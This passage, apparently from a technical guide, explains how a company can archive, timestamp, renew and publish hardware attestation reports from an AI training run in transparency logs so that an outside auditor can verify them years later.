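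Keylime requests a new quote from each server every two seconds by default. This suits an operator who wants to isolate a compromised server immediately, but an auditor five years later gains little from it. The RTMRs accumulate measurements, so a server's latest quote and event log cover everything its software has recorded since launch. The registers reset when the trust domain restarts, so frequent reports add a check that nobody restarted a server, used it for something else and then restored the original software.

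For this purpose, the timing of the reports matters more than their number. If the company attests at noon every day, it can use a server for other work every night without missing a report. Suppose instead that an outside party requests one report a day at a random moment, and the company diverts a server for one hour a day. Each request has a 23/24 chance of falling outside that hour, so the chance that all 120 do is (23/24)^120, or about 0.6 percent. An unanswered request does not prove cheating, since servers also crash, but the company would have to explain it.

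A reasonable plan for the example is daily rounds at random times, with extra rounds for the launch, every restart, any change of firmware, driver or training software, any server replacement, and the final checkpoint. Hourly rounds would also be feasible if the auditor wanted them.

### A TCB recovery in the middle of the run

When recovery 21 becomes public on day 101, the company first needs to save list 21 and its quoting enclave file, and keep its copies of list 20. It can then reappraise the reports already collected that day under list 21 to see which servers no longer count as up to date.

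The next job is to find out how disruptive the fix is. Intel labels each fix by the kind of update it needs:

| Intel's label | The fix | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| TDX_M | New TDX module | None if the hypervisor supports TDPRESERVING, otherwise a warm reset |
| MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | New microcode that the operating system can load | None if the hypervisor supports TDPRESERVING, otherwise a warm reset |
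| SGX_E | Updated Intel enclave | The operator reloads the enclave, with no reset |
| MCU_BIOS_TCBR | New BIOS containing new microcode | Reboot |
| ACM_BIOS | New BIOS containing an updated Authenticated Code Module | Cold reset |

A warm reset restarts the server without cutting its power, and a cold reset also cuts the power. Either one ends the trust domain, so training has to resume from a checkpoint. If a fix changes the BIOS, Intel also requires the owner to register the server again after the reboot, which creates new device certificates to archive.

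The new TDX module in recovery 21 fixes out-of-bounds reads and writes, in which a program accesses memory outside its intended area. Recovery 20 was harder to apply on the same generations of Xeon because one of its fixes required a new BIOS. The company still should not count on updating without a reset, since Intel's TDX guide lists updates that preserve running trust domains among the features it may cover later.

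The company now has to choose between patching on day 101 and finishing the last 19 days on the old module. The table assumes that the rest of the firmware is current.

| | Patch on day 101 | Finish unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes from the old module | 12,928 | 15,360 |
| Quotes from the new module | 2,432 | 0 |
| Status of the last 19 days under list 21 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| Status of the last 19 days under list 20 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
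| Cost | None, or one restart | None |

Patching improves only 16 percent of the quotes. The other 84 percent come from the old module whatever the company does, and they will probably count as out of date on a 2031 list. If a restart takes three hours, the company loses only 3,072 GPU-hours, about 0.1 percent of the four-month run, although the operators may dislike interrupting a stable run.

The case for patching is that the last 19 days produce the final model, and by then the flaws are public. An auditor who suspects the company has to assume it could have learned of them and used them against its own servers. That was much less likely in November, when few people outside Intel would have known the details. An unpatched server in late February is also harder to excuse. Intel supports grace periods after a recovery because an immediate change of status could cut off many users whose machines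 lack the update. That explains a delay of a few days, but this one would last until the run ended.

The company should patch on day 101 if it can update at runtime. Otherwise, it should patch at the next restart if one is due within a few days. If it decides to finish the run unpatched, it should write down the reason at the time and save the verdicts under both lists.

### Recording the join

A restart leaves a gap of several hours in the reports. When they resume, the quotes show a different module and the RTMRs have started again. To an auditor with no further information, this would look the same as a company that had stopped the run and started another. The company can connect the two halves as follows:

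1. Just before the stop, it saves a checkpoint and takes a full round of reports on the old module, with the checkpoint's hash among the inputs to REPORTDATA.
2. It stops training and installs the new module.
3. When the server restarts, the training software hashes the checkpoint it loads and adds the hash to an RTMR before it resumes training.
4. It takes another full round, and each new entry includes the hash of the last entry from before the stop.
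5. It signs a short note with the times, the server identifiers, the old and new module versions and Intel's advisory numbers, INTEL-SA-01397 and INTEL-SA-01314.

The auditor compares the checkpoint hashes from before and after the stop. Any further training during the unrecorded gap would have changed the weights, and therefore the hash. If the hashes match, the model did not change, though the servers could have done unrelated work.

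If the hypervisor supports the runtime update, the trust domain keeps running, so there is no checkpoint to reload. One round before the update and one after are enough. The company should update one server first to confirm that the new module appears in its quote.

The same applies to other changes during the run. A replacement for a failed server has its own keys and certificates, and Intel requires a new registration when an owner replaces a processor. The company has to save the current certificates before it updates GPU firmware.

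### Testing the archive before the run ends

The company should try to verify part of the archive while the servers are still running, for example on 20 February. Someone outside the team that built the archive should do it, on a computer with no network connection, using only files and software from the archive.

Testing verification with a network connection can hide gaps in the archive. In LAZY mode, Intel's cache downloads any requested list it lacks from Intel, so verification succeeds even though the archive is incomplete. In OFFLINE mode, the cache returns an error instead. Intel's tools can load saved certificates and collateral into an offline cache from a single file, so the test does not need special software. NVIDIA attestations need the same offline test, because a program that normally queries NVIDIA's revocation service may fail without a connection even when the company has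 saved the service's responses.

The sample should include entries from the first day, from both sides of every join, and from each combination of firmware and driver. The tester can add 300 entries chosen at random. If 1 percent of the entries are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Once the setup works, the tester can check everything, because even at a tenth of a second per report, 138,240 reports take less than four hours.

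The tester should then set the computer's clock to 1 March 2031 and run the sample again. The verifier will report errors about expired certificates and lists, and these should be the only errors. Resolving them requires the right settings for an offline check.

A verifier that accepts everything would also pass these tests, so some inputs should be wrong on purpose. The tester can change one byte in a quote, swap two servers' GPU reports, and supply the manifest for another driver version. The verifier has to reject all of them.

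On 20 February the company can still repair most defects, because Intel's service still provides lists 18 to 21 and the GPUs still return the certificates for their current keys. If the company failed to save the revocation answers from December, however, it can only request new ones, dated February, and note in the archive when and why it did so.

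## Proving the date with trusted timestamps

An archive can pass every offline test and still contain forgeries. Quotes have no date, so anyone who extracts a server's signing key can later create a report that appears to come from the run.

The company might not even need a stolen key. If it left one server unpatched, in 2030 it could start the 2025 software image on that server, put any checkpoint hash into REPORTDATA and collect a genuine quote with the right firmware version numbers.

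A trusted timestamp shows that an attestation report existed by a stated time. During the training run, the company sends a hash of its reports to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. This works because nobody can hash a report that does not exist yet, or later write a different report with the same hash.

### When a timestamp rules out a forgery

A timestamp's value as evidence depends on two times. T is the latest moment at which the authority could have issued the timestamp. K is the earliest moment at which anyone could have signed with the server's key outside the genuine hardware.

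If the timestamp is earlier than the first time anyone could have forged the report's signature, the genuine hardware signed the report. Otherwise the timestamp shows only that the report existed at that time, because the timestamp authority signs any hash it receives and cannot tell from the hash whether the report is forged.

K is the earliest date on which someone extracted any private key in the chain that would let them forge an attestation. On an Intel server, the PCK certifies the attestation key, so someone who extracts the PCK can create their own attestation key and certify it. K may be years before anyone publishes the attack.

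For a report that claims to come from 15 November 2025, the possibilities are:

| Earliest leak (K) | Timestamp (T) | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| March 2029 | 15 November 2025 | The server's hardware signed the report |
| March 2029 | June 2030 | The report may be genuine, or a forgery from any time between the two dates |
| October 2025 | 15 November 2025 | The report may be a forgery, but it existed by 15 November 2025 |

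In the last case, the timestamp does not make the report trustworthy, but it makes the fraud harder. The company would have had to forge each day's reports on that day for four months, without knowing what an auditor would ask in 2031 or which flaws would come to light, and it could not have revised the reports afterwards.

A timestamp proves only that a report existed by a certain date, so the company could stockpile reports. It could collect 120 quotes from each server during one week in October, then submit one batch a day for timestamping while the servers did something else. To prevent this, each report should include a value that nobody could have known earlier. The previous round's timestamp works because the company cannot predict the authority's signature. If the training software derives the GPU nonce from that timestamp and adds the timestamp to the inputs of REPORTDATA, each report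 must have been created between that timestamp and the next. With one round a day at a random time, that window is less than two days.

### Keylime's case for leaving reports unprotected

Red Hat argues that Keylime's attestation records don't need this protection because the TPM's integrity "guarantees that attestation records cannot be falsified". That is true only while the signing key stays inside the chip.

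A forger who has the key can create a record that passes every check in Keylime's replay. He makes up a new nonce, picks a timer value that fits between the neighbouring records, and signs the result. The nonce and timer checks miss the forgery because they detect copies, and this record is new. The registration record in the public log also makes the forgery look valid, since it confirms that the key belongs to the chip.

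An outsider's list of nonces would expose a forger. But Red Hat expects that Keylime will eventually not need its verifier, because the machines can record their own data. The company under audit would then choose its own nonces.

The timer offers some protection against the server in the storeroom. A record made in 2030 would have a later timer value than the chip's last real record, so the company could not insert it into the middle of the run. TDX quotes have no timer, so they lack this protection.

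Red Hat's argument is reasonable for an operator who wants to know whether an intruder has tampered with the operator's own machines. It fails when the owner of the machines is the suspect, or when the signature scheme becomes breakable. An operator who expects an outside audit should therefore configure a timestamp authority in Keylime.

### Getting a timestamp

The usual protocol is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It works as follows:

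1. The company sends the authority a hash, the name of the hash algorithm and, preferably, a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the algorithm and that the hash has the right length. It never receives the data itself, so the company's reports stay private.
3. The authority returns a signed token.
4. The company checks the signature, the hash, the algorithm and the nonce, and then the authority's certificate and revocation status. If a field is wrong, it discards the token and asks again.

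| Field in the token | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hash and algorithm | Copied from the request |
| Time | The authority's time in UTC, to the second or finer |
| Accuracy (optional) | How far the stated time may be from the true time |
| Serial number | A number that the authority never uses twice |
| Policy | An identifier for the rules under which the authority issued the token |
| Nonce | Copied from the request, if it had one |

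If a token gives the time as 12:00:00 on 15 November 2025 with an accuracy of one second, T is 12:00:01. If the token doesn't include an accuracy, the company should save the authority's published policy, which may state it.

The timestamp authority includes its own certificate in the token only if the request asks for it, and the default is not to ask. A token without the certificate will work at first, while the certificate is easy to find, but it may be hard to check in 2031. The company should always ask for the certificate.

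### One timestamp for 1,152 reports

Adams and colleagues suggest getting the timestamp within minutes or hours of the signature. In their example, the company would timestamp only the signature on each report, which dates the report but not the collateral. Intel signs and dates its status lists, but a list's issue date does not show when the company obtained its copy, and the keys that sign the lists could also leak. The auditor will depend on the company's copy of list 20, so she needs to know that it existed during the run.

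The company can stamp the reports and the collateral together, with a single request per round:

1. For each report, it writes a small file that lists the hashes of the report and of every supporting file needed to check it. It hashes this file with SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output.
2. It joins the 1,152 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 576. It repeats this until one hash is left, going through 288, 144, 72, 36, 18, 9, 5, 3 and 2. Where a level has an odd number, it adds a filler hash.
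3. It sends the last hash, called the root, to the authority.

This structure is a hash tree. To prove that a report was in it, the company supplies the partner hash at each of the eleven levels, which takes 11 × 32 = 352 bytes. The auditor hashes the small file, combines the result with the first partner, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final hash matches the root in the token, the report existed when the authority signed. She also checks that the supporting files match the hashes in the small file.

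*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, RFC 4998, 2007) defines a standard format for such proofs. The format also stores the report's own hash, so a proof has 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. The hashes in each pair go into the hash function in numerical order, so the proof does not have to record which was on the left.

The company doesn't have to store the proofs, because it can rebuild them from each day's 1,152 starting hashes. The hashes take up 37 kilobytes a day, or 4.4 megabytes for the whole run.

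Each proof can be verified on its own, so the company can show the auditor one report without the others, and deleting one report does not invalidate the remaining proofs. For the same reason, a valid proof is no evidence that the company has kept every report. To detect omissions, the auditor has to check the chain of entry hashes in REPORTDATA.

If somebody steals a key in February, the theft may not appear on a revocation list until weeks later. Adams and colleagues note that a signature may not be secure until the period for reporting a theft has ended. The company should therefore save and timestamp another set of revocation lists about a month after the run.

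### Choosing the authorities

RFC 3161 allows an organisation to run its own timestamp authority for internal use. The example company should not do this, since it would be vouching for its own dates.

A dishonest outside authority can also sign a false time, since nothing in the protocol prevents it. It cannot forge a report, though, because it has no server keys. A false date therefore helps only a company that can also produce late reports, either with an extracted key or with an old server. An honest clock error matters even less. If the authority's clock runs an hour slow, every token is dated an hour too early, which misleads the auditor only if K falls within that hour.

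Theft of the authority's key is more serious, because the thief can issue tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues require the authority to revoke its certificate in that case, and nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including genuine ones. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, which may help to separate real tokens from "false backdated tokens". The company should ask whether its authority keeps such a record and for how long. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities.

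If two authorities each issue a token for the same root, the auditor uses the later time, so the date is wrong only if both authorities failed. The authorities should have different owners and preferably be in different countries. If two governments disagree about a training run, each could choose one of the authorities.

Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping two complete sets of evidence, each with its own authority, hash algorithm and signature algorithm, because a weakness in one algorithm can affect many authorities at once. In the example, authority A could sign with RSA, an older scheme based on large prime numbers, over a SHA-256 tree. Authority B could use an elliptic-curve signature over a tree built with SHA3-256, which has a different internal design from SHA-256. Using both sets doubles the requests over the run to 240, plus a few for extra rounds.

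Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS Regulation (No 910/2014), a qualified timestamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed. The timestamp must come from a provider on an EU country's public list of approved trust services, and Article 42 requires a time source linked to UTC. A court may also accept an ordinary timestamp, but then the company has to show that it is reliable. If the company expects a European regulator to use the evidence, at least one of its timestamp authorities should be a qualified provider, and the archive should include a copy of the list showing the provider's status when it issued the timestamp. The presumption does not cover the report's contents, so a qualified timestamp does not prove that the report is genuine.

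Some methods don't need a timestamp authority's signature. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017), a design for long-term archives, includes publication in a newspaper or another widely visible medium as one such method. The company could print its daily root as 64 characters in a classified advertisement. There would be no certificate to expire or key to leak, but the auditor would need evidence that the newspaper appeared on the claimed date. Public transparency logs apply the same idea more conveniently.

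Weinert and colleagues also describe notaries that check the data before they sign. Such a notary could appraise each quote on the day and refuse to sign a bad one, but it would have to receive the reports, do much more work, and be trusted about the verdict as well as the time.

### Renewing timestamps

A timestamp token is also signed, so its certificate expires and its algorithms weaken. The solution is to get a new token that covers the old one before either happens. Weinert and colleagues describe the result as a chain in which the newest token proves that the previous one existed while its algorithms were secure, and so on back to the original report.

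Gondrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of renewal:

| | Timestamp renewal | Hash-tree renewal |
|---|---|---|
| When | The authority's certificate is about to expire, or its signature algorithm is weakening | The hash algorithm in the tree is weakening |
| What the company hashes | The old tokens | The old tokens and proofs, and every archived file |
| Hash algorithm | Stays the same | Changes to a stronger one |
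| Result | Another token in the same chain | The first token of a new chain |

Renewing timestamps takes little work. The company can put authority A's 120 tokens into a new seven-level hash tree and get one token for the root, without opening the reports.

Hash-tree renewal takes more work because a token vouches only for a hash. If SHA-256 became so weak that somebody could write a new report with the same hash as an old one, the old token would fit both, and a new signature on the old token would not help. The company therefore has to hash every file again with the new algorithm. For each file it also hashes the file's earlier chains of tokens, joins the two results and hashes them once more:

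new leaf = H( H(file) + H(all earlier chains) )

H is the new hash algorithm, and the plus sign means joining two hashes end to end. The new leaves go into a new tree, and an authority signs its root. The reports in the example total less than a gigabyte, so the computation is trivial, but someone must have kept every original file.

Hash-tree renewal cannot replace the hardware's own hashes, such as the one in REPORTDATA, but it protects them indirectly. If the inputs to REPORTDATA were timestamped under a new algorithm while SHA-512 was still strong, they cannot have been forged later to match the old quote.

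An evidence record, the complete file for one report, is valid only if the renewals happened in the right order:

1. Each token was still valid when the authority issued the next one.
2. The hash algorithm in each chain was still secure when the next chain began.
3. The newest token is valid on the day of the check.

If authority A's certificate ends on 31 December 2029 and the company renews the timestamp on 15 January 2030, the record fails the first rule. The auditor might accept it after looking into the two-week gap, but software that follows the standard will not. If a timestamp renewal and a hash-tree renewal are both due, the company needs only the hash-tree renewal, because it also covers the old tokens.

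Gondrom and colleagues mention a stolen authority key as a reason for timestamp renewal. Under their first rule, renewal after the theft comes too late because the old token is no longer valid. The practical protection is a second set of evidence. If A's key leaked in 2027, the company would still have B's tokens, and it should immediately have a third authority stamp the reports and B's tokens so that it has two sets again.

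An authority that closes can cause the same trouble by accident. Adams and colleagues require an authority to revoke its certificate when it stops using a key. Earlier tokens stay valid if the revocation entry gives a harmless reason, such as the end of operations, but all tokens become invalid if it gives no reason. The company should therefore renew its timestamps as soon as it hears that an authority plans to close, without waiting to see what reason the authority gives.

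At each renewal, the company also needs the old authority's revocation list from that day to show that the old token was still valid. The list is best stored inside the old token, where the new token's hash covers it. The evidence record has a separate field for such data, but no timestamp protects that field. Software for all this exists, such as Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library whose *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* has separate functions for the two kinds of renewal.

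### The end of elliptic-curve signatures

Intel's quotes use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the P-256 curve. NVIDIA's GPU reports use the same scheme on a larger curve. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key, which is in the archived certificate. K would then be the day that computer first worked, for all 128 servers and 1,024 GPUs. RSA has the same weakness, so if one authority used RSA and the other used ECDSA, both would fail.

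No such computer is known to exist, but governments have set dates for replacing the vulnerable schemes. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) is a draft plan for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST's Roadmap*, a web page that reproduces the draft's timetable, lists ECDSA with 112-bit strength as deprecated after 2030 and all ECDSA as disallowed after 2035. Regenscheid (2026), in slides on NIST's plans, puts P-256 in the 128-bit class, so the 2035 date applies to Intel's quotes.

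*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that a stricter executive order from June 2026 requires US agencies to replace vulnerable signatures in their most important systems by 31 December 2031. NIST's guidance, published in October 2026, also covers how long less critical systems can keep the older algorithms. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft aim to finish their own migrations in 2029. Microsoft has warned that a computer able to break the older algorithms could arrive within about five years, which would be close to the date of the example audit.

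None of these dates binds the example company, but an auditor is likely to doubt an ECDSA or RSA token that is still the newest in its chain after 2031. The servers cannot sign their 2025 reports again with a better algorithm, so the company has to rely on renewing the timestamps.

Renewing the timestamps should be enough for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Moody and colleagues do not expect this move to replace the standard hash functions, so the hash trees can stay as they are. The new token needs a signature designed to resist quantum computers, such as ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. According to Regenscheid, the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The larger size is a burden for some devices but makes no difference to an archive that needs one new token per authority.

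Once the quantum computer exists, anyone who has it can forge old tokens as well as old reports, so a post-quantum token issued after that date proves very little.

### A schedule for the example run

Certificate lifetimes differ between authorities, and the company should check the end dates before buying the service. The schedule assumes that A's certificate ends on 31 December 2029 and B's on 31 December 2032, and that each later certificate lasts about eight years.

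| When | What the company does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 to 1 March 2026 | Gets tokens from A and B straight after every round, and saves both authorities' certificates and revocation lists | Each report needs a date before any key leak |
| April 2026 | Saves and stamps the latest revocation lists, and a list of every file in the archive | Late reports of stolen keys, and later deletions, will show |
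| Every March | Checks both authorities' certificates and plans, and any news about the algorithms | Only the newest token in each record needs watching |
| First half of 2029 | Renews A's tokens, with a post-quantum signature if one is available | A's certificate ends in December |
| Autumn 2030 | Renews B's tokens with a post-quantum signature, and A's again if the 2029 token used an older scheme | Neither record should depend on RSA or ECDSA at the audit |
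| 1 March 2031 | Gives the auditor both records | The newest token in each has to be valid on this day |
| First half of 2036 | Renews A's tokens | The 2029 certificate is about to expire, and the second product's records must last until 2038 |
| If a hash algorithm weakens | Does a hash-tree renewal for the affected record | Timestamp renewal would not help |

If no authority offers post-quantum tokens by autumn 2030, the company should renew with the older schemes and publish the root of each new tree in a newspaper, because a quantum computer cannot alter printed copies. It should then get post-quantum tokens as soon as it can. A named person or team should be responsible for the annual check, because the archive will be three years old at the first renewal and the people who built it may have left.

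## Publishing the evidence in a transparency log

A timestamp shows when a file existed, but it doesn't show whether the company stamped other files and left them out of the archive. Suppose server 40 produces a quote on 9 January with a measurement the company cannot explain. The company restarts the server with the approved image, collects a second quote, continues the chain of entry hashes from the second quote and deletes the first. Every remaining timestamp token still verifies. The company could also keep two chains and show one archive to the auditor and the other to a regulator.

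A transparency log is a public, append-only record. If the company has to enter each day's root there, it must choose between the two quotes that day, without knowing what anyone will ask in 2031. The company cannot withdraw the entry, and the auditor and the regulator see the same entry.

A log cannot reveal reports that were never submitted to it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) warns that signers can refuse to register their statements, or register only some of them. The log holds only hashes, so the company can still lose or destroy the report behind an entry, leaving the auditor with a hash that matches nothing in the archive.

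### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Most logs use the hash tree from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree so that its shape depends only on the number of entries. With seven entries it looks like this:

```
               H1-7
             /      \
         H1-4        H5-7
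        /    \       /   \
     H1-2   H3-4   H5-6   H7
     /  \   /  \   /  \
    H1  H2 H3  H4 H5  H6
```

H4 is the hash of entry 4, H3-4 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined, and so on up to the root. The log puts one byte in front of the data when it hashes an entry and a different byte when it hashes a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, and the auditor checks it the same way as the proofs for a timestamped round. For entry 4, the proof consists of H3, H1-2 and H5-7.

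A consistency proof shows that a later tree still begins with all the entries of an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H1-4, when the log had four entries. The proof for the seven-entry tree is the single hash H5-7, because hashing H1-4 with H5-7 must give the new root. If she had saved the root at three entries, she would need H3, H4, H1-2 and H5-7. She would rebuild the old root from H1-2 and H3, then the new one from all four hashes. If the log had changed or removed any of the first three entries, at least one of the two results would not match.

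For 138,240 reports with one entry each, the tree has 18 levels, because 2^17 is 131,072 and 2^18 is 262,144. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 18 hashes of 32 bytes, or 576 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most 19, or 608 bytes. The company can also log only each day's root, and join the proof from report to root with the proof from root to log:

| What the company logs | Entries in the log | Longest proof for one report |
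|---|---|---|
| Every report, in a log of its own | 138,240 | 18 hashes, 576 bytes |
| One root a day, in a log of its own | 120 | 7 + 11 hashes, 576 bytes |
| One root a day, in a shared log with a billion entries | 1,000,000,000 | 30 + 11 hashes, 1,312 bytes |

The log periodically signs a tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root. If no new entries arrive, Laurie and colleagues require the log to sign the same root again with a fresh time, so that readers can tell it is still running.

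### Witnesses and monitors

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one with the company's entry for 9 January and one without, and sign heads for both. Each reader's proofs would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer systems reduce that trust with witnesses. A witness is an outside server that stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log produces a new head, the log sends the witness a consistency proof from the old head to the new one. The witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid.

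One cosignature shows only what one witness saw. The site transparency.dev, from a community that builds such logs, describes a rule that requires signatures from N witnesses in a fixed group of M. Two conflicting trees can both pass only if at least 2N − M witnesses sign both, which means one dishonest witness when three of five must sign and three when four of five must sign. The calculation holds only if all readers use the same group, since a log could otherwise show a different tree to each group of witnesses. The company should therefore name the witnesses before the run begins.

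Witnesses do not check what the entries contain, so a nonsense entry gets the same cosignatures as a good one, and someone has to read the log to find it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) makes this point about software packages: an attacker who releases a malicious version cannot hide its log entry, but the maintainers get a warning only if they watch for new entries under their name.

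For the example run, the company could pay an outside monitor to check every day that the expected entry has arrived, verify the new head against the previous one, and keep copies of both. The monitor would also notice an entry the company did not make, which would suggest someone had stolen its submission key.

### Making gaps visible

The auditor can recognise a missing entry only if she knows which entries to expect. Before the run starts, the company should write a schedule and log its hash. The schedule commits the company to the following:

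- It logs one numbered entry by noon UTC each day, covering the previous day's round, and a closing entry after the last round.
- Each entry is the root of a tree with a fixed number of slots, and the schedule assigns each processor and GPU to a slot.
- If a device produces no report, its slot holds a signed note with the reason.
- Reports from extra rounds, such as those around a restart, go into additional slots in the same day's tree.

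With this schedule, the auditor can detect some omissions but not others:

| What happened | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The company skipped 16 December | Entry 47 follows entry 45 |
| Server 57 was out of service on 9 January | Nine notes in place of nine reports |
| The company logged a report and later deleted it | A hash with no file behind it |
| The company discarded a report before noon the next day and collected a better one | Nothing unusual |
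| The company trained on servers that are not in the schedule | Nothing unusual |

The log therefore gives the company about a day to discard a bad report, instead of five years. Random requests from an outside party shorten this period further, because the company has to answer within minutes. The requester can choose all 120 request times before the run, log a hash of the list together with a long random number, and reveal both afterwards. The company then cannot claim that a request never came, if the requester also kept evidence of sending it.

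A log outage can make an entry missing or late without any wrongdoing. The public instance of Rekor, the log that Keylime uses, aims for 99.5 percent availability, according to Sigstore, the project that runs it. That target allows 14.4 hours of downtime over the 120 days. Submitting each root to a second log makes it less likely that an outage leaves a gap.

### Rekor

Sigstore built Rekor to record software signatures, but Rekor accepts the signed hash of any file. Sigstore released the current version, version 2, on 10 October 2025, three weeks before the example run. It planned to make version 2 the default for the public log but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, so a company that wants version 2 has to select it. Version 2 would require changes to client software, and the move to post-quantum signatures will require more, so the project may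 make both sets of changes together.

Version 1 of Rekor returns a signed timestamp with each entry. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 does not, and client software gets one from a separate timestamp authority. The example company needs no extra step, since it already collects tokens from two authorities. A company that relied on version 2 alone would have proof that its entry was in the log but no signed date for the entry.

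Version 2 also dropped several entry types, including the one for RFC 3161 tokens, so the company would have to log a token by signing its hash like any other file. It's easier to include each round's tokens in the daily tree.

Rekor divides its log into shards, each a separate tree with its own web address. Sigstore freezes the old shard shortly after it opens a new one. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the documentation for a tool that can use the log, describes yearly shards, with the old ones archived as static files. A training run that continues past New Year may have entries in two shards, and no consistency proof connects separate trees. The company can connect them itself by including the last proof from the old shard in the first daily tree it logs in the new one.

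The log returns an inclusion proof when the company uploads an entry, and Sigstore advises users to store the proof with the signed file. Storing the proof matters more in version 2, which has no search index and no lookup by hash. To check an entry in 2031, the auditor needs the saved entry, its proof, the signed tree head and the shard's public key. Sigstore distributes the public keys in a file called the trusted root, so the archive and the monitor should each keep a dated copy.

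Release 2.0.1 added support for witnesses on 10 November, nine days into the run. Earlier entries can still benefit, because a later tree head covers every earlier entry in the same shard. The company can compute a new proof for the 1 November entry against a tree head that witnesses signed in December.

### SCITT and its receipts

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF standard for logs that accept signed statements about any product. The IETF published its architecture and receipt format in June 2026, after the example run had ended. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipt format. The web interface for submitting statements, described in *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May. The company could still use SCITT for later renewals or its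 next run.

The company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof. To verify it, the auditor computes the root from the entry and the proof, then checks the service's signature on that root. She needs the service's public key but no connection to the service, so she can still verify receipts after the service closes. The company can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

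The registration policy could help prevent gaps. The standard lets a service consider the current state of its log, so a service could refuse entry 47 until it has entry 46. The service must log the policy and keep enough data for an auditor to repeat its checks.

A SCITT receipt need not contain a date and may expire, so the company should ask for dated receipts with no expiry date. The order of log entries need not match the order in which the company signed them. If someone steals the service's key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and start again with a new key. The company then has to resubmit the entries removed from the log and rely on its timestamps for the original dates. The standard does not name an operator, so the company must find a service whose contract covers ten years or more.

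### A log run by the company

The company can also run its own log and send the tree heads to outside witnesses. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes adding such a log to a small server with public tools and existing witnesses. In his design, one party does the issuing and runs the log, while Certificate Transparency gives these jobs to separate organisations.

An individual draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026 describes a similar arrangement for an operator's records. The entries are usually hashes of signed records. The operator sends signed tree heads, which the draft calls checkpoints, to witnesses, who check each one against earlier checkpoints and keep or countersign it. A SCITT service can act as a witness.

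This log adds almost nothing to an audit unless witnesses sign its tree, because the company being audited could otherwise rebuild the whole tree in 2030. Witnesses would refuse to sign a tree with altered entries. The company could still abandon the log and start another, so it has to publish the log's name and key before the run.

Laurie and colleagues describe an orderly way to close a log. The operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final tree head and can then destroy the signing key. The auditor cannot confirm that the company destroyed its key, so she should rely on the witnesses' signatures on the final head. She also needs the log's files from the company, unless a monitor kept a copy, because the witnesses hold only tree heads and cannot restore lost entries.

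### Intel's status lists on a blockchain

Automata, a company that builds attestation tools for blockchains, stores Intel's collateral in contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The contracts hold this supporting data but not the reports from the company under audit. They could still help the auditor, because Intel will have withdrawn list 20 by 2031 and her only other copy may come from that company.

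When someone submits a TCB status list, the contract checks Intel's signature and rejects the list if it has expired or is older than the one the contract holds. Each contract handles one list number, so list 21 does not overwrite list 20, but a newer copy of list 20 replaces an older one. The contract may therefore hold only the last copy of list 20 that anyone submitted, perhaps from early 2027. The auditor could find the November 2025 copy only by searching the blockchain's history, and only if someone submitted it before it expired.

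If she finds it, the block's date gives her evidence from outside the company of when that list was public. The evidence lasts as long as someone keeps a full copy of the chain.

| Option | Who keeps it running | How to check an entry after it closes | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekor | Sigstore | Saved proof, tree head and shard key | The hash, the signature, and the signer's key or certificate |
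| SCITT service | Whoever runs the chosen service | Saved receipt and the service's key | Depends on the service, but each statement names an issuer and a subject |
| Company's own log | The company, with outside witnesses | Saved proof and the witnesses' signatures on the final head | Tree heads, including the number of entries |
| Automata's contracts | The blockchain's operators | A copy of the chain's history, then Intel's signature | Intel's lists, which are public anyway |

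### Logging without revealing the run

Red Hat calls attestation records extremely sensitive. A quote with its certificate identifies one machine and its exact firmware, which would help an attacker find unpatched servers. A company cannot remove a record it publishes in a public log by mistake, so it should never publish raw reports there.

Hashes can also reveal the size and length of a training run. If the company logged one entry per report, a competitor would see 1,152 new entries a day. At nine reports per server, that means 128 servers with eight GPUs each, and the dates of the first and last entries show how long the run took. Steele and colleagues point out that a receipt alone can leak this kind of information, because it contains the size of the log.

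The company can avoid these leaks as follows:

1. It adds a random 32-byte number to each file before hashing it, and keeps the number in the archive. A proof for one report contains its neighbour's hash. Without the random number, someone who receives the proof could guess at a short note, such as "server offline", and confirm the guess.
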